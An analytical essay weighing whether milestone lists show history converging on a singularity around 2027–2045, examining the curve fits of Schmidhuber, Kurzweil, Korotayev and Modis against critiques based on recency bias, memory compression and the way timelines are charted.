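# Is history accelerating toward a singularity, or does it only look that way from the present?

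## The case that history is speeding up toward a date this century

Accelerating change is the idea that the major turning points of history, and of evolution before it, have come at shorter and shorter intervals. By one common dating, about two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, about six thousand between farming and writing, and about fifty between the first aeroplanes and the first satellite. Several authors have listed and dated such milestones, measured the gaps between them, and extended the pattern to a date at which the gaps would shrink to nothing. Their dates fall between about 2027 and 2045. Most of them link the date to a technological singularity, a predicted period of change too fast or too deep for anyone to foresee what lies beyond it, usually attributed to machine intelligence.

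Some people who have studied the pattern think the acceleration is real and will continue. Others think it comes from how people remember and chart the past. A smaller group thinks history did accelerate but that the acceleration is now ending.

The disagreement affects how people forecast AI. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). Two months later the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, together with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). People usually base such statements on what AI systems can do now and how fast they are improving. If history has been converging for thousands of years on a date in the next two decades, that would be a separate reason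 to take them seriously.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Much of the argument turns on the shape of a curve. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. Hyperbolic growth follows the formula k/(t* − t), where t is the current date, t* is a fixed date in the future and k is a constant. Its percentage rate rises as t* comes nearer. Logistic growth looks exponential at first, is fastest at its midpoint and levels off at a ceiling, and people often call its graph an S-curve. Suppose three quantities all start at 1 and all take ten years to reach 2:

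| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic, 20/(20 − t) | Logistic, ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value | 3.6 |
| 40 | 16 | – | 7.4 |

At year 10 nobody could tell from these figures which curve was which. Only the hyperbola has a mathematical singularity, a date at which the formula goes to infinity. Its doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5 and so on. These periods add up to 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 20. The exponential also grows without limit, but it has a finite value at every date.

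A mathematical singularity is a property of a formula and need not correspond to any event. Nothing on Earth can happen infinitely often per year, so when a hyperbola fits real data, the data must leave the curve before t*. Panov, LePoire and colleagues, who take the long-run pattern seriously, place the singular point no more than a few decades away in *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, but call it unattainable for this reason.

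### Where the idea came from

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, wrote in the early twentieth century of an Omega point at which humanity would reach its next level. The American historian Henry Adams had by then already extrapolated an accelerating curve. The mathematician John von Neumann introduced the word "singularity". His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, in a passage quoted by Panov and colleagues, that von Neumann thought ever-accelerating technology gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added a mechanism in 1993. In the University of Sydney's summary, Vinge's singularity is the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and starts to improve itself, so that change becomes too rapid for people to predict or control.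 Teilhard, von Neumann and Vinge did not offer a list of dates that a critic could check, which came only later.

### Schmidhuber's halving intervals

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist best known for his work on neural networks, began with computers. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) lists the "greatest moments in computing history": Wilhelm Schickard's mechanical calculator in 1623, Charles Babbage's design for a programmable computer in 1834–40, the theoretical work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing and the first working programmable computer between 1931 and 1941, and the World Wide Web in 1990. The gaps are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years. If they keep halving, the next upheaval comes 25 years after the Web, in 2015, the one after that 12.5 years later, and so on. The gaps after 1990 add up to 50 years, so he put the Omega point around 2040.

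He called this a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking". He set aside the transistor and the microchip as predictable, incremental progress. Both belong to the half-century between 1941 and 1990, and the halving disappears if either is counted as a milestone.

Three years later Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, extended the pattern to the whole of human history. He took a human lifetime as 80 years and marked the dates 2⁹ lifetimes before 2040, 2⁸ lifetimes before 2040, and so on down the powers of two. Near each date he found what he called the subjects of the major chapters in history books, and he asked readers to allow an error of "not much more than 10 percent" on each date. He also suggested that the pattern might only reflect how people remember the past. The table converts his lifetimes into calendar dates. The forecasts in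 the last two rows come from a companion paper, Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Schmidhuber's events (selected) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BCE | Modern humans begin to colonise the world from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BCE | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BCE | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BCE | Writing; Sumer and Egypt |
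| 32 | 520 BCE | Greek democracy, science and philosophy; major Asian religions |
| 16 | 760 CE | Printing in China; spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, Renaissance, printing in Europe, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, germ theory |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
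| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |
| 1/4 | 2020 | Forecast: many computers exceed the brain in raw computing power |
| 1/8 | 2030 | Forecast, put as a question: runaway self-improving machine minds |

Some of these entries are accurate. Writing, for example, appeared in Mesopotamia a little before 3000 BCE, well within the margin of error. The date for the bow and arrow looks much too recent. Archaeologists working at Sibudu Cave in South Africa have found small stone points about 64,000 years old that look like arrowheads. If they are right, the bow is three times as old as Schmidhuber's date and belongs before the first row of the table. For the 1400 entry, ten percent of 640 years is 64 years, so the window runs from 1336 to 1464. That includes Gutenberg's press but excludes the Mongol Empire at its height (the late 1200s) and the start of the Reformation (1517).

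Schmidhuber has since changed some of his dates. On 29 December 2025 he revised *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), a survey that closes with the history of the universe. In it he still has history converging on Omega "in the year 2040 or so", but he now starts from the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, and divides the time remaining before Omega by four at each step. The results include the origin of life (3.5 billion years before Omega), the first mammals (220 million), the first stone tools (3.5 million) and controlled fire (800,000). Modern humans now begin to colonise the world 50,000 years ago, instead of about 41,000 in the 2006 series, and agriculture begins 13,000 years ago instead of about 10,000, both changes of more than 20 percent. He reports that he also tried thirds, fifths and harmonic proportions and that "only quarters seem to work", although his earlier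 series used halves.

Schmidhuber was confident that the 2015 upheaval, "if any", would involve universal learning algorithms and programs akin to his Gödel machine, a design for software that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Deep learning did transform AI research in the 2010s, so a sympathetic reader could say he got the date right. But the method was different, and in the 2025 revision he writes that such mathematically optimal systems are still not practical and that modern AI runs on neural networks. His forecast for 2020 is harder to score because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude.

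The new series skips 2015 and 2020, going straight from about 1990 to about 2029, when, he writes, "many predict that cheap AIs will have a human brain power". The final period that follows, of about 13 years, might bring more subjective change than the previous 13,000 years. He tells readers to take all this with a grain of salt.

Schmidhuber has come to see the remaining obstacles as more physical. When Schmidhuber (2012) repeated the historical argument in an update, the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman replied that he saw no reason to think such work would close the gap between machines and squirrels, nest-building birds or human toddlers. Schmidhuber now says, similarly, that no robot can do what a plumber or a capuchin monkey can do. In September 2026, he wrote in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) that self-improving software had become practical,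 but that full self-improvement would also require hardware that improves itself. His question about 2030 is therefore still open, and by his account the answer depends partly on manufacturing.

### Kurzweil's law and his charts

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist, did more than anyone else to popularize the idea, chiefly with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Schmidhuber left the cause of the pattern he found mostly open, but Kurzweil proposes one, which he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns. He argues that each stage of evolution or technology produces better tools, which bring about the next stage sooner. Genes allowed complex bodies to evolve, brains allowed the invention of technology, and engineers now use existing computers to design new ones. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. In his account, the pressure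 to find a replacement then grows, a new technology takes over (as transistors did from vacuum tubes), and the successive S-curves together produce continued exponential growth.

Parts of this feedback argument are hard to deny. But even if each stage helps the next, each will arrive sooner only if that help outweighs any increase in the difficulty of the next problem. Kurzweil offers the milestone charts as evidence that over the long run it has.

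He calls these charts "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how long ago a milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Agriculture, for instance, appears at 11,000 years ago, about 6,100 years before writing and the first large civilisations. The Industrial Revolution appears at 225 years ago, 125 years before modern physics, electricity and the aeroplane. In two of the versions both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. The points in these versions form a nearly straight diagonal from the top corner (billions of years ago, with gaps of billions of years) down toward the present.

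Kurzweil gets the year 2045 from the falling price of computing, not from the charts. He calculated that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is about the capacity of all human brains combined if each performs 10¹⁶, as he estimated. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add a billion times that capacity annually, and he judged this a large enough break to call the Singularity. The year is thus a threshold he picked on an exponential curve, not a point where a formula becomes infinite.

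He kept the date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), along with his 2029 date for human-level AI. The newer book extends the record of computing prices and adds large language models as evidence. It also puts more weight on people merging with machines and multiplying their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. In November 2026, Orf (2026) still put the singularity within 19 years, or by 2045, in a *Popular Mechanics* piece reprinted by a Croatian newspaper.

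### The hyperbola that fits two lists

The strongest quantitative version of the case comes from Russia. According to *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018), the Moscow physicist Alexander Panov made a small but useful change in 2003. He plotted the milestone rate, which is one divided by the gap between milestones, where Kurzweil would plot the gap itself. A gap of 100 years becomes a rate of 0.01 milestones per year. This turns Kurzweil's chart upside down, so the curve climbs toward the present, and one can fit a growth formula to it and solve for t*.

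Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, fitted curves to both Kurzweil's and Panov's milestones. For Kurzweil, he used the "canonical milestones", a list that the forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled and Kurzweil later charted, because he could not trace the data behind Kurzweil's other chart. The best-fitting end date was 2029, which gave a milestone rate of 2.054/(2029 − t) in year t. Panov's own list gave about 1.9/(2027 − t). Korotayev let the exponent on the time remaining vary in both fits, and the best values were 1.003 and 1.01, close to the exponent of exactly 1 in a pure hyperbola. The R² values were 0.9989 and 0.9991, where 1 would mean that the formula accounted for all the variation.

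The formula gives one major shift per century around 1829, two hundred years before the end date. It gives one per millennium two thousand years before that date, and one per billion years two billion years before it. The rate rises tenfold each time the remaining time shrinks tenfold.

Korotayev objects that Kurzweil's chart shows hyperbolic rather than exponential growth. Exponential growth would put the points on a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. Instead, they curve upward there and straighten out only when both axes are logarithmic, as a hyperbola's points do. When the rate y doubles, its yearly increase doubles under exponential growth (dy/dt = ry) but quadruples under hyperbolic growth (dy/dt = y²/k). Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil explains mathematical singularities correctly in the same book but never notices that his own chart has one.

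Korotayev is right about the arithmetic, and Schmidhuber's series shows why people confuse exponential and hyperbolic growth. In that series each gap is half the time remaining until 2040, so the milestone rate in year t is 2/(2040 − t), almost the same hyperbola that Korotayev found. Each gap is also half the one before, so the gaps shrink exponentially from one milestone to the next, even though the rate grows hyperbolically in calendar time. Kurzweil's computing prices, by contrast, follow an exponential in calendar time, which has no end date.

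Korotayev's equation fits the gaps with an R² of 0.999, but they range from six billion years down to 45, about eight powers of ten. Over that range, a formula can score very well and still miss individual gaps by a wide margin. The equation gives a gap of 124 years for the Industrial Revolution, close to the list's 125, but 1.07 million years for the first stone tools, where the list has 1.65 million.

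The end date is less certain than the curve. Moving it from 2029 to 2045 changes the time remaining from the birth of agriculture by about 0.15 percent, but the time remaining from 1950 by 20 percent. The estimated date therefore depends almost entirely on the last few entries. Panov's final gap is the 41 years from the information revolution of 1950 to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Multiplying that gap by 1.9 and adding the result to 1950 gives 2028. A reader who doubts that the end of the Soviet bloc belongs in a series with the Cambrian explosion has reason to doubt the 2027 date as well. Korotayev also points out that Kurzweil has lately given the date 2029, but Kurzweil's date is for human-level AI, so the two predictions are about different events.

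Korotayev is most impressed that two independent lists of milestones yield such similar equations. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and neither knew of the other's project. Korotayev compared their references and found no source in common. Modis had relied on Western works in English, while Panov's 30 references were 18 Russian works, nine translations into Russian and three Western works in English. Their milestones also differ. Modis has 27 in the version Korotayev used and Panov has about 20, and only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date in both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis names ten milestones and Panov seven, with little overlap. Korotayev had expected similar equations but was surprised by how close they were. He adds that the curve closely resembles one that Heinz von Foerster fitted to world population in 1960. He takes all this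 as a sign of a real regularity in the growth of complexity on Earth, though he reads the end date as the start of a slowdown.

Panov cannot have copied Modis, and one eccentric choice of milestone cannot have produced both curves. Deliberate curve-fitting is also unlikely, since Korotayev reports that neither man had tried to fit this equation to his list. But lists compiled from separate bibliographies are less independent than separate measurements, because Modis and Panov were both scientists looking back over the same past from shortly after 2000. If people at any date tend to pick out more milestones from the recent past than from the remote past, two of them working separately would produce the same curve, and it would point to a date not long after they wrote.

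## The case that the pattern comes from memory and from the charts

Schmidhuber raised this possibility himself in the 2006 paper that presented his series of halved lifetimes. Born in 1963, he admitted to being "very interested in witnessing the Omega point" and noted that he should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040. He might therefore have picked patterns that suited his wishes and ignored others. He thought Kurzweil could have done the same. Kurzweil had supported his charts with lists by a range of authors, but all of them were contemporaries, and people in earlier ages might have seen the past quite differently.

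Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525 looking back on European printing (around 1444), Columbus's first voyage (48 years later) and the Reformation (another 24 years later). If the gaps kept halving, the remaining ones would add up to 24 years, and history would converge around 1540. The example stretches the dates slightly, since Gutenberg's first printing is usually put nearer 1450. Schmidhuber adds that there have always been prophets announcing the end, but most of them did not get their dates from lists of inventions. The astrologers who alarmed much of Germany by forecasting a flood for February 1524, for example, worked from a conjunction of planets.

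His more general suggestion is the memory-compression hypothesis. People, and the history books of whole societies, may give the same amount of space to intervals that double in length as they recede. The period between two and four lifetimes ago would get about as much space as the period between four and eight. Only a few "important" events would survive from each interval, so important events would always seem to be speeding up toward the present.

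### Why forgetting would produce a hyperbola

Suppose a compiler picks one milestone from each of these intervals, so that each milestone is about half as old as the one before. More generally, let each age be 1/r of the previous age. After a milestone of age a, the next has age a/r, and the gap between them is a × (1 − 1/r). The milestone rate is the reciprocal of this gap, which is k/a with k = r/(r − 1). The exponent on the age is exactly 1 for any r, and halving (r = 2) gives k = 2.

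Korotayev's fits were very close to both numbers. Selective memory could therefore produce the hyperbola that impressed him, even if major changes had happened at a steady pace. The table compares the two explanations over the last 11,000 years of the canonical milestones. Ages count back from 2000, and all figures are in years.

| Canonical milestone | Age | Gap to the next | Memory: half the age | Korotayev's formula |
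|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 5,500 | 5,370 |
| Writing, the wheel | 4,907 | 2,470 | 2,454 | 2,403 |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 1,219 | 1,201 |
| Fall of Rome, use of zero | 1,440 | 901 | 720 | 715 |
| Renaissance, printing | 539 | 314 | 270 | 277 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 113 | 124 |
| Modern physics, aeroplane | 100 | 50 | 50 | 63 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 25 | 38 |

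In most rows of the table, the two predictions are too close for the real gaps to favor either. The last row fits the memory hypothesis poorly. Someone writing in 2000 measures ages from 2000, so in its simplest form the hypothesis puts the singular date at 2000, whereas Korotayev's fit puts it at 2029. A strong recency bias should also have produced milestones near 1975 and 1988, but the list has none between 1950 and 1995. One could repair the hypothesis by supposing that people treat the last thirty years or so as a single stretch whose importance they cannot yet judge. That would replace a with a + 30 and move the date to about 2030. This seems plausible, but it is an extra assumption, and one or two gaps are not enough to test it.

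Schmidhuber also proposed a variant in which memory allocates on the order of 1/n units to all events more than n time units old. If he meant 1/n for each event, this is the same hypothesis as before, because the interval from n to 2n is n units long and gets a roughly constant total. But he compares the rule to his Speed Prior, which assigns probabilities to data according to how long a computer needs to produce them, and in that prior 1/n is the total for everything beyond n. If he meant the total here too, memory per year falls as 1/n², and so does the milestone rate. Korotayev's exponents, both close to 1, would rule out that version.

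*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, a blog post from January 2006, derives the same formula from the way people draw timelines rather than from forgetting. Anyone who wants to fit both the remote past and the last few decades on one page needs a logarithmic scale, and spreading events evenly along that scale automatically makes each gap proportional to its age. The blogger tested this by fitting a straight line to Modis's gaps and ages on ordinary axes. The R² was 0.7, a much looser match than Korotayev's 0.999, though on ordinary axes a few very old milestones almost entirely determine the fit.

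Either mechanism would also explain why Modis's list agrees with Panov's, if both men looked for roughly the same number of major events. That number sets k. A sparser list with r = 3 would give k = 1.5, and a denser one with r = 1.5 would give k = 3. Korotayev (2025) has since republished the analysis in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*. Lists from other centuries would help the analysis much more than additional lists from the early twenty-first century.

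### How Modis built the canonical milestones

Modis started with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. After critics objected that the choice could be biased, he searched for lists by other people. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) combines thirteen lists, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and a new one of his own. Modis took 302 dates from these lists and sorted them into time buckets that widen logarithmically into the past. He chose the widths so that "each bucket receives one cluster of milestones", and used the peak of each cluster as the date of a canonical milestone.

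This procedure pushes the spacing toward a constant ratio. The canonical milestone at 430 million years ago covers the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles. The *Britannica* list has separate entries for land plants, amphibians, insects and reptiles, all between 420 and 340 million years ago. Near the present, 1900, 1950 and 1995 each have their own canonical milestone. The canonical list takes 25 steps from 10 billion years ago to 50 years ago, and the average step divides the age by a little over two.

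Modis spotted a similar effect in one of his sources. Sagan had compressed the history of the universe into a single year, in which one second represents almost five centuries. His last eleven entries, from the first dynasties of Sumer and Egypt to the present, are 400 or 500 years apart and show no acceleration. Modis complained that Sagan seemed to be "driven by the structure of the time buckets". The complaint is fair, but a critic could make it about logarithmic buckets too.

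Another weakness is that the most recent milestones, at 1950 and 1995, are essentially Modis's own judgement. Modis found that only Sagan, among the other twelve sources, addressed the twentieth century, and he compiled his own list partly to cover it. These milestones strongly affect the estimated date of the singularity. With Korotayev's constant, the 45-year gap after 1950 taken alone implies a singularity in 2042, and the 50-year gap after 1900 implies 2003.

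But the buckets cannot have created the whole pattern. If the 302 dates had been spread evenly over the age of the universe, they would have been about 50 million years apart, and the recent buckets would have been empty. The dates were already crowded toward the present in the source lists. Some of that crowding comes from Modis's choice of sources, because three of the thirteen lists, which together contain 60 dates, cover only the ancestry of humans and other primates.

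### The dispute over Kurzweil's charts

The biologist PZ Myers made much the same criticism of Kurzweil, who counts the appearance of mammals, primates and humans as steps toward the Singularity. In a passage quoted in *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), Myers pointed out that "we can find similar taxonomic divisions in the cow lineage" and asked whether cows were on course for the Singularity too. The milestones in the history of cattle also get closer together. The first mammals lived roughly 200 million years ago, the first even-toed hoofed mammals about 55 million and the first bovids about 20 million. People domesticated cattle about 10,000 years ago, and breeders published the first herd book in 1822. Any living species has an accelerating history if one follows only its own branch and divides it more finely near the tip. Kurzweil could reply that only the human branch led to technology,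 which would justify his interest in it, but the spacing of the early milestones would still depend on how finely biologists classify our relatives.

Myers also accused Kurzweil of combining several events into one point to keep the line straight. *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), a blog post on Kurzweil's book, gives the example of the telephone, electricity and radio, which share a single point. Each was arguably as revolutionary as the computer, and plotting them separately, about 15 years apart, would spoil the line. The chart's scales also make errors hard to see. On an axis that covers ten powers of ten, doubling a value moves the point by only 3 percent of the axis.

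Kurzweil answered the charge of hand-picking events with a chart of fifteen lists by other people, most of whom had no interest in proving acceleration. The lists scatter around the same diagonal, which is a good defence against the suggestion that he rigged the data. It does not meet Schmidhuber's objection, because the compilers were all modern and most of the lists were collected by Modis, who included his own.

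Another argument extends the trend line toward the present. The political blogger Kevin Drum thought Kurzweil was probably right about intelligent machines but noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the chart to the previous month and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then. This is because the gap between inventions on the chart is proportional to their age. If each gap is half the age, an invention made two weeks ago should have had a successor a week later.

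Kurzweil replied by email that nobody should extend a log-log plot, because its time axis cannot reach into the future and its only purpose was to show that change had accelerated in the past. For a forecast, he said, time should go on an ordinary axis, as in another of his charts, which showed how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and later devices. He is right that Drum's extension proves nothing about inventions in 2005. But his rule is a little too broad, since a formula fitted to the points can be extended in calendar time however the points are plotted, as Korotayev does. And if the milestone charts show only past acceleration, as Kurzweil says, the title "Countdown to Singularity" is misleading, and the charts don't support 2045 or any other date.

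Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, went further in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), using Drum's chart to argue that the line would have pointed to "now" at almost any time in history. Kelly wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800 (Franklin died in 1790), he too would have concluded that the singularity was upon him. Kelly reposted the essay in 2026 with a note calling the technological singularity an ongoing illusion that will always appear to be about to happen.

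Kelly mistakenly writes that exponential growth is a straight line on a log-log graph. The line is straight only if the time axis is linear. His point about exponentials still holds on a chart with linear axes, where the end of the curve looks nearly vertical wherever the chart stops. If the chart is redrawn to include another ten years of growth, the part that looked nearly vertical becomes a gentle slope, and the new end looks nearly vertical instead. The milestone charts need a different argument because their horizontal axis measures time before the present. A line on which gaps are proportional to ages therefore always runs toward the date the chart was drawn.

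Whether Franklin would have seen that line is a question of fact. If Korotayev's formula describes real events, major changes in 1800 were occurring about once every 110 years. An unbiased observer at the time would have found no recent run of gaps of 20, 10 and 5 years, and the line would have levelled off at around a century. Kelly is right only if recency bias is strong enough that an observer in 1800 would have found such a run anyway, and he assumes that it is.

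Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that exponential growth is smooth and that the Singularity is not a discrete event. He said he had borrowed the word to evoke the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past, and not to suggest infinity. He also argued that equal doublings can have very unequal effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but a later doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed the world. This seems to me his best reply, since a smooth curve can cross an important threshold. But finding that threshold requires studying computers and brains, and the spacing of past milestones does not show where it lies.

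### Forecasts from earlier dates

The obvious test is to look at what people thought in other periods. *A Cute Gimmick* offers a list that someone might have drawn up in 1906: printing 450 years earlier, the steam engine 200, the railway 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. The gap between each event and the next is 30 to 60 percent of the earlier event's age, close to the halving rule. The blogger joked that humans had been due to transcend biology around 1945. But he chose the events in 2006 to make a point, so the list shows only that such a pattern is easy to construct.

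Henry Adams, the historian who had extrapolated an accelerating curve before Teilhard, is a witness from the period. In his 1909 essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", he divided history into phases and proposed that each lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before. He gave the mechanical phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would then last about 17 years, to 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four, which would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". He allowed that the mechanical phase might run for another century. If it did, the next two phases would last 20 years and about four and a half years, and thought would reach its limit in about 2025.

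Adams shows that an educated person in 1909 could feel that history was about to converge, as Kelly's argument requires. He is weaker evidence about memory, because he took his square-root rule from a loose analogy with physics and had no list of milestones to fit it to. He is also only one man, remembered in this debate because he made such a forecast, and nobody has counted the historians of 1909 who saw no convergence coming. His date of 2025 is close to Korotayev's 2027 and 2029, but that looks like luck, since he reached it by adding a round hundred years to one phase.

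### What studies of collective memory have measured

There is good evidence of recency bias. In 2005 the psychologist James Liu and colleagues published a survey that asked people in twelve societies, six Asian and six Western, to name the most important events in world history. The answers concentrated on the recent past and on politics and war, especially the Second World War. In a follow-up published in 2009, respondents also named the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraq War, which were then only a few years old. However, scientists compiling lists of evolutionary turning points may well be less biased than the public, and the surveys do not show how steeply perceived importance falls with an event's age.

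Other researchers have measured the curve directly. In 2019 Cristian Candia, César Hidalgo and colleagues tracked attention to songs, films, athletes' biographies, scientific papers and patents. They found that attention fell quickly while people still talked about a thing, then more slowly, sustained by written records. The fast phase ranged from about 5 years for music to 20 to 30 years for biographies. Their formula is a sum of two exponentials, which differs from 1/age. Under a 1/age rule, attention halves each time age doubles, as from 100 to 200 years or from 1,000 to 2,000, while an exponential halves in the same number of years each time. In 2022 Naoki Igarashi and colleagues found a closer match to 1/age in Wikipedia page views for disasters, attacks and deaths of famous people. Views fell exponentially for ten or eleven days and then followed a power law, the family of curves that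 includes 1/age.

Measured forgetting sometimes roughly follows a 1/age curve, but only over days or decades. Nobody has shown that it does so over thousands of years, let alone billions, and exponential forgetting clearly does not extend that far. If attention halved every century, an event 10,000 years ago would keep less than one part in 10²⁹ of its original share, yet farming is on almost every list that covers the period. Geologists and archaeologists learned about events such as the Cambrian explosion and the start of farming from rocks and ruins, not from memory, so a bias in the older part of the lists must come from what survives in the ground and what modern authors find interesting.

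Physical remains are also evidence that bias doesn't explain all of the acceleration. People made stone hand axes of broadly the same type for more than a million years. They may have invented many things in wood, hide or cord that have rotted away, and some changes that seemed large at the time may look trivial now. But metal and fired pottery last well, and archaeologists find neither in layers from that period.

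## The case that the acceleration was real and is ending

Modis, who compiled the canonical milestones, has argued since 2002 that they point to a slowdown. He thinks major changes really did come faster and faster for billions of years, but that the rate has peaked or is about to. Kurzweil used the same milestones to argue that a singularity is coming.

### Turning gaps into complexity

Modis wanted to know how much complexity each milestone added to the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all his milestones were equally important, reasoning that a list of only the biggest turning points leaves little room for variation. On that assumption, the complexity a milestone adds is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it, so a milestone followed by a gap of 50 years added twice as much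 as one followed by a gap of 100.

Modis measures complexity only by the gaps between milestones, so his measure is equivalent to the milestone rate. Oddly, this makes the complexity added by the transistor depend on the date of the internet. A long gap could also mean that the milestone before it was unusually important, but Modis rules this out by assuming that all milestones are equally important. His claim that the growth of complexity has peaked is based only on the fact that the gaps have stopped shrinking as they used to.

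He plotted these values against each milestone's number in the list, from 1 to 28, because against calendar time the curve is flat for billions of years and then almost vertical. He fitted two curves. In the first, an exponential, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before, so each gap between milestones is a little under half the previous one. In calendar time this curve is a hyperbola, like Schmidhuber's series. The second, the growth rate of a logistic, rises to a peak and then falls symmetrically.

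Modis preferred the logistic curve, at a confidence level of 70 percent against 30 percent for the exponential, and put the peak near 1990. Each percentage matches the result of a standard goodness-of-fit test, which gives the probability that a correct curve would fit at least this poorly by chance, not the probability that the curve is correct. By that test, neither curve fits badly. The table shows the gaps, in years, that his two fitted equations give for the end of the list.

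| Gap after | Actual | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 125 | 130 | 108 |
| Modern physics, aeroplane (1900) | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy (1950) | 45 | 29 | 42 |
| Internet, human genome (1995) | unknown in 2002 | 13 | 38 |
| The milestone after that | unknown in 2002 | 6 | 45 |

Among these recent gaps, only the one from 1950 to 1995 clearly favours the logistic. Modis had just one source for the milestones of the last hundred years, so he could not estimate their errors from the spread between sources and gave them the average error of the other milestones. He had no data for the falling half of the curve and got it by assuming symmetry. Following it to the end, he concluded that the universe was about halfway through its life, with some 15 billion years left.

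### How the forecasts have done

In 2002 Modis counted his forecasts from the year 2000. He later counted from 1995, the date of the last milestone, which is the correct place to start measuring the gap to the next one. From that date, the exponential curve predicts new milestones in about 2008, 2015 and 2018, and infinitely many by about 2021, while the logistic curve predicts the next two in about 2033 and 2078. In an update twenty years after the original paper, Modis reported that none of the exponential curve's first three milestones had appeared, and took this as confirmation that there was no need for a singularity.

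Infinite change by 2021 was never possible, so the better test is whether the individual milestones arrived, but Modis had no rule for deciding what counts as one. The predicted dates also depend on the choice of curve. Korotayev's hyperbola, which is fitted to the same list but reaches infinity in 2029, would put the milestones after 1995 near 2012, 2020 and 2024. A generous reader could match the first to deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition in 2012.

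In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) made AI the last of 14 turning points in a new list for human history that starts with the control of fire. He judged AI comparable in importance to the internet. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) dated the AI milestone to 2023 and expected the next cluster of milestones, probably including bioengineering and quantum computing, around 2050. He also acknowledged in that paper that nobody can measure complexity directly.

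If AI counts as a milestone, the gap after the 1995 milestone was 28 years. AI came about 15 years later than on the exponential curve and ten years earlier than on the logistic curve. The logistic forecast was closer, especially in proportion, because the actual gap was more than twice the exponential forecast but about three-quarters of the logistic one. However, 28 years is shorter than any gap on the 2002 logistic curve, whose minimum was about 38. By Modis's own measure, complexity grew faster after the supposed peak of 1990 than before it. His new fit moves the peak into the twenty-first century, between the internet and AI.

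The last four gaps on the new list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. No gap is longer than the one before, so the predicted decline has not yet begun. But the gaps are shrinking more slowly. Over the whole list, each gap is on average 2.2 times as long as the next, compared with only about 1.5 times over the last three steps. That result depends on very few dates. If Modis had dated AI to 2012, the final gap would be 17 years and much of the slowdown would disappear.

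### Exponentials and S-curves

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) also makes a general argument that doesn't depend on milestones, which is that every exponential in nature is the early part of an S-curve. When a logistic S-curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13 percent of the ceiling the difference is 15 percent, which Modis considers large enough for most people to tell the curves apart. At 50 percent the exponential is twice as high.

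He adds that a process below about 10 percent of its ceiling is too small to affect society seriously. Any trend that already worries people should therefore have room to grow only about 7- to 14-fold. This second step is much weaker than the first, because computers were running banks and airline reservations by 1980, and the amount of computation a dollar buys has since risen many thousands of times.

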